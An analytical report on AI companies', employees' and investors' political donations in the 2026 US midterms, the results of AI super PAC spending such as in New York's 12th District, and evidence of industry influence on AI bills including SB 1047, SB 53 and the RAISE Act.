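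Two days after the statement, following a meeting with Senator Bernie Sanders, Altman said he did not plan to donate to the midterms himself but sympathised with people in the industry who did. He said he would prefer to see money out of politics altogether, but that OpenAI had to be able to fight back if competitors joined in using money against it, according to Sina Finance (2026), a Chinese news service. OpenAI may therefore still donate one day. By October he was saying that the industry's election spending had failed, as Charles (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*.

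In late September Axios named OpenAI among the backers of an outside group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, which plans to work with local politicians on standards for data centres and to head off bans on building them, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. The alliance is due to start work in 2027, after the midterms. Backing it does not contradict the June statement, which covered super PACs and campaigns. If the backing includes money, it would be harder to reconcile with Lehane's reason for abstaining, because OpenAI would share control with several other organisations.

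### Employees' own money

Most employees who donate give much less. Transformer found 302 donations from Anthropic employees directly to campaigns, worth more than $880,000, in FEC records through the end of March 2026. The average was over $12,500 for each employee who gave, which implies about seventy donors. The median donor gave $6,500 in total. A few large donors raised the average, including one who gave more than $146,000 across many campaigns. OpenAI employees made 162 donations worth more than $300,000. Both counts may miss small donors, because campaigns do not have to itemise a person's gifts until they pass $200.

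The two companies differ mainly in how many employees give. According to Mission Local's figures, which run to June, 45 Anthropic employees gave Bores's campaign an average of about $5,600 each, and 16 OpenAI employees gave an average of about $5,400. For Scott Wiener's campaign, the averages were about $5,900 at Anthropic and $5,500 at OpenAI.

Direct gifts let the campaign choose how to spend the money, and they can add up to a large sum. Together the 45 Anthropic employees gave Bores about 25 times the $10,000 that a company PAC could have given. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Transformer that candidates also like to avoid the risk of an outside group making a mistake on their behalf. A gift from an engineer also attracts less attention than super PAC money. In September about a hundred Democratic campaign staffers signed an open letter urging party leaders to refuse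 Leading the Future's money, but no comparable campaign has opposed gifts from individual AI researchers.

Some employees also gave much larger sums to super PACs, which have no contribution limit. Five people at Anthropic gave a combined $2.2 million to Public First PAC, more than twice what Amodei gave. A sixth, the researcher Daniel Ziegler, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores. At Google DeepMind, one engineer's $250,000 gift to Public First made up most of the roughly $320,000 that the lab's staff gave to federal races.

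At OpenAI, some staff used their own money to oppose the side their president was funding. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC for stronger AI rules, began in June 2026 with money from tech employees, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026). Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven current OpenAI employees gave it more than $215,000. Two of them gave $205,000 of that, according to filings to June. One donor, the research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, also gave $200,000 to Dream NYC. He told WIRED that he had spent four years working to reduce the harm AI might do, and feared the research would "have gone to waste" without rules to hold companies accountable.

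Anthropic's staff are more likely to give to Bores and Wiener because of a community they share with OpenAI's donors than because their employer wants them to. OpenAI's staff gave similar amounts to the same two candidates while their president paid for ads against one of them, so their employer's wishes can't explain their donations. Many people in San Francisco's AI safety circles follow effective altruism, a movement that tries to put money where it will do the most good, and people have recommended particular candidates on LessWrong, a forum popular in those circles. Employees of several AI safety nonprofits gave to the same campaigns.

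Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that another reason is that these workers are hard to replace, so they can more safely disagree with their bosses in public. Anthropic may still affect the total indirectly, since a company founded over safety concerns will tend to hire people who share them, and it has made some of them rich.

### Investors' money

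Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and they are the largest donors to Leading the Future. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, described the network as funded largely by an OpenAI executive or OpenAI investors. The description is fair, but readers could mistake it for a claim that OpenAI indirectly funds the network.

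Sources differ even on whether the investors or their firm gave the money. Transformer and Bloomberg Government attributed it to the two men, while Stan wrote that Leading the Future took $50 million from the firm, Andreessen Horowitz. The tracker's 47% for the firm comes to about $94 million, so it must include substantial money beyond the gifts to Leading the Future. The difference between a firm's money and its founders' may not matter much politically in a partnership the founders control, but it matters for a company like OpenAI, which has other shareholders, a board and thousands of employees.

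An investor with stakes in many companies may also want different rules than any one of those companies does. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was backing SB 315, which a group supported by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed. Counting Andreessen Horowitz's donations as OpenAI's would make it appear that OpenAI had funded opposition to a law it had endorsed.

### Tests for attribution

To judge whether a gift is the company's, it helps to ask who pays, who decides, who benefits, and who is told about it beforehand or in whose name it is given.

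| Gift | Who pays | Who decides | Who benefits | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to Public First Action | The company | The company | Supporters of stronger rules, including Anthropic | Everyone, because Anthropic announced it |
| Meta to its super PACs | The company | The company | Meta and other developers | Anyone who reads the filings; most of the groups' names give no hint |
| The Brockmans to Leading the Future | The couple | The couple, after general advice from Lehane | Developers and investors who want light rules | OpenAI's political chief knew; filings name the couple |
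| The Brockmans to MAGA Inc. | The couple | The couple, as far as anyone has shown | Trump; OpenAI only indirectly | Filings name the couple |
| Amodei to Public First PAC | Amodei | Amodei, as far as anyone has shown | Supporters of stronger rules, including Anthropic | Filings name Amodei |
| Employees to Bores | The employees | The employees | Bores | Filings name each donor and employer |
| Andreessen and Horowitz to Leading the Future | The investors | The investors | Their firm and the companies it owns shares in | Filings name the donors |

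The main test of whether a gift counts as the company's should be who paid for it. If company funds pay for a gift, it is the company's, whoever's name appears on it. This includes a gift to a super PAC from a bonus that an executive received on the understanding that it would go there, an arrangement that would also be illegal. The next test is who decided on the gift. If a manager tells staff which candidate to support, their gifts are in substance the company's, even though the money is theirs.

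A company's benefit from a donation is much weaker evidence that the money counts as the company's, because political donations usually help people who had nothing to do with them. A law that eases the rules on OpenAI also eases them on Google, but that doesn't make Brockman's donation a gift from Google. A company's knowledge of a donation is mainly useful as a clue to who decided on it. Lehane's advice to Brockman gave OpenAI's political chief a chance to shape the gift and gave a candidate some reason to see it as a signal from OpenAI, but it does not make the money OpenAI's.

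Brockman's gifts are worth reporting beside OpenAI's name because his wealth comes from the company, he helps to run it, and politicians who want its goodwill will notice where his money goes. Some critics would object that leaving the gifts out of the company's total lets executives off too lightly. But if money counted as OpenAI's because it came from OpenAI shares or salaries, Cerón Uribe's donations would count as well, and OpenAI would have been paying both to elect Bores and to defeat him.

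A fairer tracker would therefore have two columns. The first would list only what the company paid for or directed. The second would list gifts by people close to the company, with their names and jobs, and note where the company's political staff advised on the gift or the company funded a connected group. On current evidence, OpenAI has nothing in the first column for candidates or super PACs. The Brockmans' $50 million would go in the second, with a note about Lehane beside the half that went to Leading the Future. Anthropic has $40 million in the first column, all of it restricted, and Amodei's $1 million in the second, with a note about Public First Action.

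Sam Altman is also chairman of Tools for Humanity, a start-up he co-founded, which gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. His personal donations to federal candidates were much smaller. Mission Local found that he gave $7,000 to Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who had introduced a bill on AI security. Counting all the money its leaders control would add the start-up's $5 million to OpenAI's total, although the money came from a different company and OpenAI's shareholders had no say in it.

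Elon Musk's donations show even more clearly why one rule is needed. He gave at least $276 million to help Republicans between July and mid-October 2026, Shultz noted, which is more than the tracker's total for all 18 companies. Musk has as much control over xAI as anyone has over an AI developer. If the Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. counts as OpenAI's, Musk's gifts also count as xAI's, which makes xAI by far the largest political donor in the industry.

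## What the 2026 election spending achieved

The donors expected their election money to bring results. It might change who wins, change what candidates say about AI, or make officeholders wary of opposing the people who spend it. Each effect needs its own evidence, since a group can back a loser and still frighten politicians who watched the race. The Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, is relevant to all three effects and accounted for about a third of the money that AI super PACs spent on federal races in 2026.

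### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

Bores, a former computer engineer and a member of the State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. When he ran for the House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up, Leading the Future made him its top target and attacked him through its Democratic arm, Think Big. Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, 2026). His main rival, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law and supported a moratorium on new data centres (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Defeating Bores was therefore unlikely to produce a congressman who favoured light regulation.

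Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. In March, Public First Action gave reporters a poll that put Bores at 20%, one point ahead of Lasher and two ahead of Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family. By then Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million attacking Bores, and a group supporting him had spent about $600,000, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

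Most of the money supporting Bores came late. Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent about $3 million on him by early June and about $15 million by the end. On 23 June Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind, and Schlossberg was a distant third.

Published totals for the race differ by almost $6 million, mainly because they cover different groups. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, counted $21.3 million from the two main networks. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, added other groups that supported Bores. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $13.2 million in support of Bores, which matches Sledge's total when added to Leading the Future's $8.1 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $15.03 million for the same support. The campaign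 ended in June, so the difference between the two trackers must come from how they handle filings, such as late or amended reports, not from new advertising.

| Total | Against Bores | For Bores | Groups included |
|---|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | $8.1 million | $13.2 million | The two networks, in Sledge's count |
| About $23 million | $8.1 million | $15 million | The two networks, with Transformer's figure for Bores's support |
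| $27 million | $8 million | $19 million | The two networks and other groups for stronger AI rules |

The other groups include You Can Push Back and Dream NYC. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, funded the first, and several AI company employees funded the second. An earlier version of Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that both groups spent money on Bores before the final weeks.

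Leading the Future's spending could have lost Bores the few thousand votes he needed. But Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put $10 million behind Lasher, Rogelberg noted, and observers expected Lasher to win. AI groups spent about $11 million more for Bores than against him, so neither candidate had a clear advantage from these outside donors. Anyone who credits Leading the Future with the result also has to explain why the much larger spending for Bores did not win him the race.

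Calvin drew the opposite conclusion, that a backlash against the attacks had turned Bores from a little-known candidate into one with a chance of winning a seat in Congress. Piper (2026) had made a similar argument in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* the day before the vote. The March poll fits this account, because Bores was level with the leaders when spending on attack ads was about three times his supporters' spending on ads. However, the poll came from a group that backed him, a one-point lead is within any poll's margin of error, and a little-known candidate usually gains support as a campaign goes on. His supporters' later spending makes the final result even harder to attribute to a backlash.

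Leading the Future did not celebrate, and its co-founder Josh Vlasto said it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". In a news report that Encode AI republished, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Public First's work, said he was eager for another expensive fight. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed". He told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

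In his victory speech, Lasher told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He then pledged to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. Leading the Future had defeated Bores, the candidate Public First backed, but the winner agreed with Public First on regulation. The result doesn't show that the money changed the district's position on AI, since both leading candidates had supported the RAISE Act from the start.

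### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Of this, $50.2 million was meant to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans. This split overstates the industry's support for Democrats. White's method appears to count an attack on one Democrat in a primary as help for that candidate's Democratic rivals, which would put the whole $27 million from Bores's race on the Democratic side. Without that race, more of the money was meant to help Republicans.

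AI super PACs' largest spending on a competitive November race was in South Carolina. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* later put the figure at $5.2 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Some of the money had earlier helped Graham win a primary runoff, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

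Most of Leading the Future's other general election money went to safe seats. The network had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's analysis, and about $10 million by the end, according to Stan. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. That figure came out five days before the vote, and Leading the Future did about a quarter of its general election spending after 26 October, so the final share may differ.

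White found that 72% of the money went to competitive races, far more than the 5%, but the 72% combines AI with cryptocurrency groups and includes primaries. Ohio's Senate race, where crypto groups spent about $64 million, accounts for a quarter of the combined total, and the primary in New York's 12th District accounts for about a tenth. AI groups spent money on close primaries but mostly stayed out of the races that would decide control of Congress.

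Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised the data centre buildout. That may explain the retreat, but donors also have ordinary reasons to favour safe seats. A contribution to a secure incumbent's re-election is cheap, carries little risk of an embarrassing defeat, and helps someone who will be voting on AI bills next year.

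*What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993. One of the Senate gains was in North Carolina, where Citation Needed's *Elections* lists no AI super PAC spending, so AI money was evidently not needed for Republicans to lose seats. Graham's defeat alone does not show whether she would have lost by more without the $4.8 million, or by less if voters had not associated her with data centres.

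### Why win rates mislead

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, little better than a coin toss. White's counts add up to 84 wins in 92 races, slightly below Fairshake's claim, but the difference hardly affects the comparison.

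About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent supported losing candidates. The candidates it supported lost three of its four competitive general election races, including the one in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) described election night as an enormous loss for the crypto industry.

A 92% win rate is compatible with these losses because it counts every race equally, regardless of how much was spent. Suppose a group spends $150,000 on each of 80 safe incumbents and $10 million on each of 10 close races, and loses only the close ones. It would win 89% of its races even though 89% of its money went to losing candidates. The example is plausible, since White found 26 seats in which crypto groups had each spent about $150,000.

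Both AI networks also had strong records in the primaries. CNBC reported that Leading the Future's side had won 25 of 28 by early July and that Public First had lost only the one in which it backed Bores. Such records may mean little. In Texas, Leading the Future backed Jace Yarbrough, who won a Republican nomination after his runoff opponent withdrew, The Texas Tribune reported. In another Texas district, the group spent $579,000 on Tom Sell's runoff, but only after he had won 40% of the first-round vote, more than twice any rival's share. Think Big also spent more than $700,000 supporting Dan Koh in a Massachusetts primary where he led by 15 to 20 points.

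The money may have mattered more to Chris Gober, a Republican in a crowded Texas primary for an open seat. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting him. Voters in such primaries often know little about the candidates and cannot choose between them by party, so advertising can influence them more. Gober might have won without the group's spending, but his win is better evidence of influence than a safe incumbent's re-election.

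Few of the networks' races were competitive in November. The table covers those that White had listed as decided by the morning after the vote, and uses Stan's figure for South Carolina.

| Race | Network and position | Spending | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout, in the primary | $509,000 | Buckhout lost |
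| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First for Rhett Marques, in the primary | $960,000 | Marques lost |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First against Gabe Evans | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts, in the primary | $263,000 | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future's side therefore lost both its races, and Public First's won two of three. Five races are too few to show that one network was better at choosing candidates. All five candidates were Republicans, so in a year like 2026 the network that opposed one of them had an advantage. In three of the races, the spending had also already succeeded once, because it went to primaries that the networks' candidates won.

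Public First's record looks worse by dollars spent than by races won. Citation Needed counted $23.3 million in spending by the network across 14 races, and 56% of it supported Bores, who lost. Adding Marques, who also lost, brings the share to about 61%.

Leading the Future spread its money more widely, spending $37.6 million across 50 races by Citation Needed's December count. Attacks on Bores made up 22% of that and support for Graham another 14%. Citation Needed counts a goal as achieved when a candidate the industry supported wins or one it opposed loses. By that rule, the New York primary was a success for Leading the Future, although the winner had co-sponsored the law that made Bores a target. A win rate based on policy would count that race differently, but calculating it would require checking every winner's position on AI.

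### What the advertisements talked about

A super PAC could influence the debate about AI without winning elections, by persuading voters to care about it or pushing candidates to take a position. The networks' advertising suggests they rarely tried. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, published by the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Koltai used Google's public archive of political ads to see what the groups had run from January to late October, and FEC filings to trace the money behind them.

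The ads often mentioned Donald Trump and his movement, with opposite messages for each party's voters. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm called Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First did the same in Texas, where its Republican arm's ads for Carlos De La Cruz were friendly to Trump and its Democratic arm's ads for Colin Allred were critical of him.

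Online video is only part of a campaign's advertising, and a count of ad campaigns gives a small purchase as much weight as a large one. But reporters found the same pattern on television and in the mail. The Texas Tribune found that American Mission's television ad for Jessica Steinmann, a Texas Republican, promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation" but did not mention AI. Fortune (2026) reported that ads and fliers from AI and crypto groups in the March Illinois primaries mostly promised to fight Trump and support liberal policies.

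In at least one exception, Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside the two networks, ran an ad in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit. The group supported Senator Roger Marshall, who lost his seat.

Avoiding the subject of AI makes sense if the aim is only to elect someone. Voters who dislike AI may still support a candidate who promises to fight Trump, or to stand with him. But a victory won this way doesn't show what voters want done about AI. Both networks avoided the subject, including Public First, whose position on regulation was closer to public opinion. This suggests that Public First also doubted AI would decide many votes.

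Candidates were more open about AI on their websites. Steinmann, for example, wanted fewer regulations so that the United States could beat China to dominance in AI. A candidate might write such a page to attract a super PAC, or a super PAC might choose the candidate because of it. Comparing archived versions of the websites from before and after the networks announced their support would help to show which happened.

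Money does not always dictate what candidates say. Public First, which wanted to preserve state authority over AI, supported Texas Republican Alex Mealer with about $234,000. Mealer told The Texas Tribune that she favoured "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and wanted to write Trump's AI framework, which asks Congress to override burdensome state laws, into law. Public First either accepted the disagreement or did not look closely at her position.

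Bores told The Intercept that the money spent on his New York race raised AI's profile, according to Bot Mutiny. He is probably right about the press coverage, but a congressional primary with more than $20 million of AI money was bound to produce stories about AI money. Lasher already supported AI rules before the spending, so the spending did not change his mind.

### Was there a backlash?

In a statement after the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Stan also noted that most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races had lost. Those defeats are weak evidence that voters rejected Leading the Future's policies, because candidates backed by Public First lost too.

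The evidence of anger about data centres is stronger. Voters sided against them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, and these votes measure opinion on the issue more directly than a vote for a senator does. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that this anger had helped Democrats win. The label "Data Center Darline" stuck to a candidate backed by Building the Future, a Leading the Future group that campaigned for candidates friendly to data centres.

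Even that anger had limits. In Utah's June primary, Representative Blake Moore beat a challenger who had tried to make a large proposed data centre a central issue, Axios reported. Moore had not directly opposed the project but had called for local communities to have a say over its water use. A Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but ranked only 29th out of 39, according to Rogelberg.

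People can dislike data centres without knowing or caring who pays for a campaign ad. In Illinois, the AI and crypto money itself became a controversy, even though the ads rarely mentioned either industry. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, campaigned against AI super PACs and won his race for the State Senate. These examples show that attacking the money can be a workable campaign message, but not how many votes it changes. A better test would compare Republicans who received AI money with Republicans in similar seats who did not, to see whether the first group did worse than expected.

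Leading the Future's statements changed during the year. In March, after mixed results in Illinois, Vlasto said the network looked forward to working with leaders who would "prioritize innovation over doomerism", according to Shapero and Nazzaro. By June he was emphasising guardrails, and the network later endorsed the law Bores had sponsored. It had called for a national framework all along, so the change may have been mostly in tone. Even so, the change suggests the network did not believe voters had endorsed light regulation.

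### Whether officeholders became more cautious

The networks may not need to win many elections if the threat of spending is enough to influence lawmakers. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". He thought Leading the Future was warning that anyone who regulates AI without the industry's input will become a target, and Public First was promising to help those who do. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) also described the spending as partly intended to send a message.

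Scholars disagree about how election spending produces influence. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that policymakers will probably listen to a heavy-spending industry and "may be afraid of making them angry". Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the groups were mainly trying to elect "kindred spirits" who already agreed with them. He added that new members might have little influence and that much would depend on which party held the majority. On that view, Leading the Future's strategy looks weaker now, because half of its spending supported Republicans, and Democrats will control both chambers in 2027.

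Crypto offers a precedent for the fear that Vandewalker described. After Brown lost his Ohio seat in 2024, Fairshake took credit, and Brian Armstrong of the crypto company Coinbase boasted that opposing crypto was "a good way to end your career". White argued that much of Fairshake's leverage depended on this reputation. Brown's return in 2026, despite $64 million of crypto spending on the race, makes such threats less credible from both crypto and AI groups.

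Most of the politicians who have spoken publicly about AI money sound undeterred. Lasher kept his position on regulation, and Fiefia promised to continue his work on AI in the State Senate. But reporters are more likely to hear from politicians who defied the industry than from those who quietly dropped a bill. A lawmaker who never introduces an AI bill for fear of the kind of spending Bores faced leaves no vote or statement to count.

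Politicians can also draw mixed lessons from Bores's experience. He lost, but the attacks on him attracted about $15 million from Public First and made him nationally known. A legislator who sponsors a prominent AI law might reasonably expect similar help, but the sponsor of an obscure bill might not, since Public First had spent money in only 14 races by October. The threat of attack ads therefore probably deters lesser-known lawmakers most, since they would struggle to answer even a few hundred thousand dollars' worth. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent, enough to pay for many such ads.

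## Whether company influence changed the text of AI rules

Researchers can look for company influence by comparing a bill's drafts, though this misses bills that were never introduced. If the companies' political work affects regulation, some drafts should change in ways that match what the companies asked for. Such matches are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that a company caused the change, and harder still to show that the change harmed the public.

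### Access, agenda-setting, influence on text and capture

People use the word "influence" for several things that need different evidence.

| Concept | Meaning | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A company can put its case to someone with power over a rule | Calendars, attendee lists, emails, accounts from people who were there |
| Agenda-setting | A company affects which problems and solutions officials consider | An idea that appears in company documents before it appears in officials' plans, with no other obvious source |
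| Influence on text | A rule's wording differs from what it would have been without the company | Dated drafts, an earlier request for the same change, and a reason to doubt that officials would have made it anyway |
| Regulatory capture | Regulation serves the industry in place of the public because of the industry's own influence | Proof of influence, and proof that the public is worse off as a result |

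Meeting a politician does not necessarily change a rule. Two days after Amodei dined with Trump in September 2026, the president was still telling reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Some scholars define capture more broadly than others. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who used the term for any process through which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". That definition would include a company persuading a legislator to correct a drafting error. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, requires both a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence that produced it. This excludes bad policy that companies had no part in, as well as successful lobbying for a good law. The narrower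 definition is more useful here, but anyone applying it must first decide what the public interest requires.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

In March 2025, before Congress took up federal preemption of state AI laws, OpenAI proposed a form of it in comments on the White House's planned AI strategy. Developers who worked voluntarily with the federal government would get relief from state AI laws. Google's comments also called for preemption. In May the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Amodei argued against it in the New York Times that month. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

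The companies probably helped put preemption on the agenda, but they were not its only source. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a pause on state AI laws in 2024, and many Republicans disliked the idea of California setting rules for the country. The House text also differed from OpenAI's proposal because it required nothing from developers in return.

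Congress tried and failed again at the end of 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They published it to collect comments from industry, researchers and the public before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft was much less generous to the companies than what the House had offered a year earlier.

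| | House text, May 2025 | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the override | Ten years | Three years |
| State laws affected | Most laws regulating AI models and systems | Laws "targeting the development of AI models" |
| New duties for large developers | None | Address and disclose catastrophic risks; audits twice a year |

Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes the scope and the risk duties, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the audits. Anthropic had wanted federal safety duties, so it could claim some credit for the change. The Senate vote is a simpler explanation, since it had shown that an override of state laws with nothing attached could not pass. Tech Times reported that House Democrats still rejected the new version within hours, and Roll Call's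 *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### The June 2026 executive order

The clearest change to a federal text was in an executive order. A draft from May 2026 asked developers to give the government access to advanced models 90 days before release. The version Trump signed on 2 June asked for access about a month before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

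Accounts differ on why Trump delayed signing. PPC Land, a marketing news site, relayed a consultant's view that the delay followed industry pushback, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. The accounting firm EY wrote that both industry and White House officials had raised concerns about innovation. Trump said he disliked parts of the text and did not want to "get in the way" of the American lead over China, according to Fortune (2026).

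These explanations are compatible, because Trump may have heard the argument about China from the industry. There is fairly good evidence that somebody in the industry affected the order. But none of these accounts names a frontier developer that asked for 30 days, and Sacks is an investor with his own views, so the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI or Meta in particular caused the change. The stakes were also lower than they appear from the numbers. Fortune reported that the administration had described the earlier version as voluntary too, and EY noted that several leading developers had agreed in early May to give the government early access anyway.

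Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) claims more broadly that the AI industry's spending on the incoming Trump administration from late 2024 brought clear "returns" in influence over policy. The timing alone cannot prove this. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order months before anyone gave to Trump's second inauguration, so those gifts cannot explain the repeal. They might still have helped donors be heard on later decisions.

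### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

The best-documented case of a company changing an AI bill is SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Scott Wiener that never became law. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill only if it was amended. Among other changes, it wanted to remove a proposed new state agency and stop the state from penalising developers for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred.

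In August Wiener removed the agency from the bill and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. He said the amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic and others in the industry, though Anthropic did not get everything it asked for. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

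A dated request, a matching amendment and the sponsor's explanation are about the strongest evidence outsiders can get that a company influenced a bill's text. But Wiener also had other critics to satisfy, including academics and members of Congress from his own party, so he might have made some of the changes without Anthropic. Whether the changes hurt the public is a separate question. They will seem a serious loss to someone who thinks the state must be able to act before a disaster, but an improvement to someone who doubted that a new agency could judge safety plans.

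After the veto, Newsom turned to the expert group that Cuéllar co-led, and Wiener built SB 53 largely on its recommendations. The new bill relied on disclosure and created no new liability for catastrophes. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. The final law gave OpenAI a small part of this by letting a state agency accept a federal standard for reporting incidents if that standard is at least as strict, but developers must still meet the law's other requirements.

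In early September legislators also removed SB 53's requirement for independent audits. Technology companies had fought audit mandates in other bills, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a few days after the change. The timing could suggest a bargain, but legislators also needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and few firms were qualified to audit a frontier model. The removal is therefore weaker evidence of one company's influence than the SB 1047 amendments, where a letter and the sponsor's explanation connect the company's request to the changes.

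The companies may have had more effect on SB 53 through their existing practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, and the law made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. Legislators found it easier to require something the companies had shown to be practical. This kept compliance costs low, but a company can no longer quietly drop its framework when a competitor gets ahead.

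### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and technology companies and their trade groups then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or weaken it. Hochul proposed a rewrite based closely on SB 53. In December she signed the bill after legislators agreed to pass most of her changes the following year.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As agreed in December 2025 |
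|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that spent more than $100 million on computing power for training | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Largest fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Largest fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |

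The changes followed months of lobbying, and almost all of them favoured developers. This is probably the strongest case of industry influence on a state AI law that took effect, although the influence was collective. The AI Alliance, a group that Meta co-founded with IBM, advertised against the bill. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained in June that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the version Hochul signed.

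Hochul had other reasons to change the bill. Two large states with matching laws are easier to defend than two with different ones, and Trump had just ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Much of the new wording came from Wiener's law rather than a lobbyist's draft. But consistency between states was also one of the industry's main arguments, so the text would have been much the same whether Hochul sincerely wanted consistency or gave in to the companies. The 72-hour deadline suggests that she did not simply give the companies what was easiest for them, because she would then have copied California's 15-day deadline too.

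Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, which California had removed from SB 53. The requirement stayed in the law despite Build American AI's reservations.

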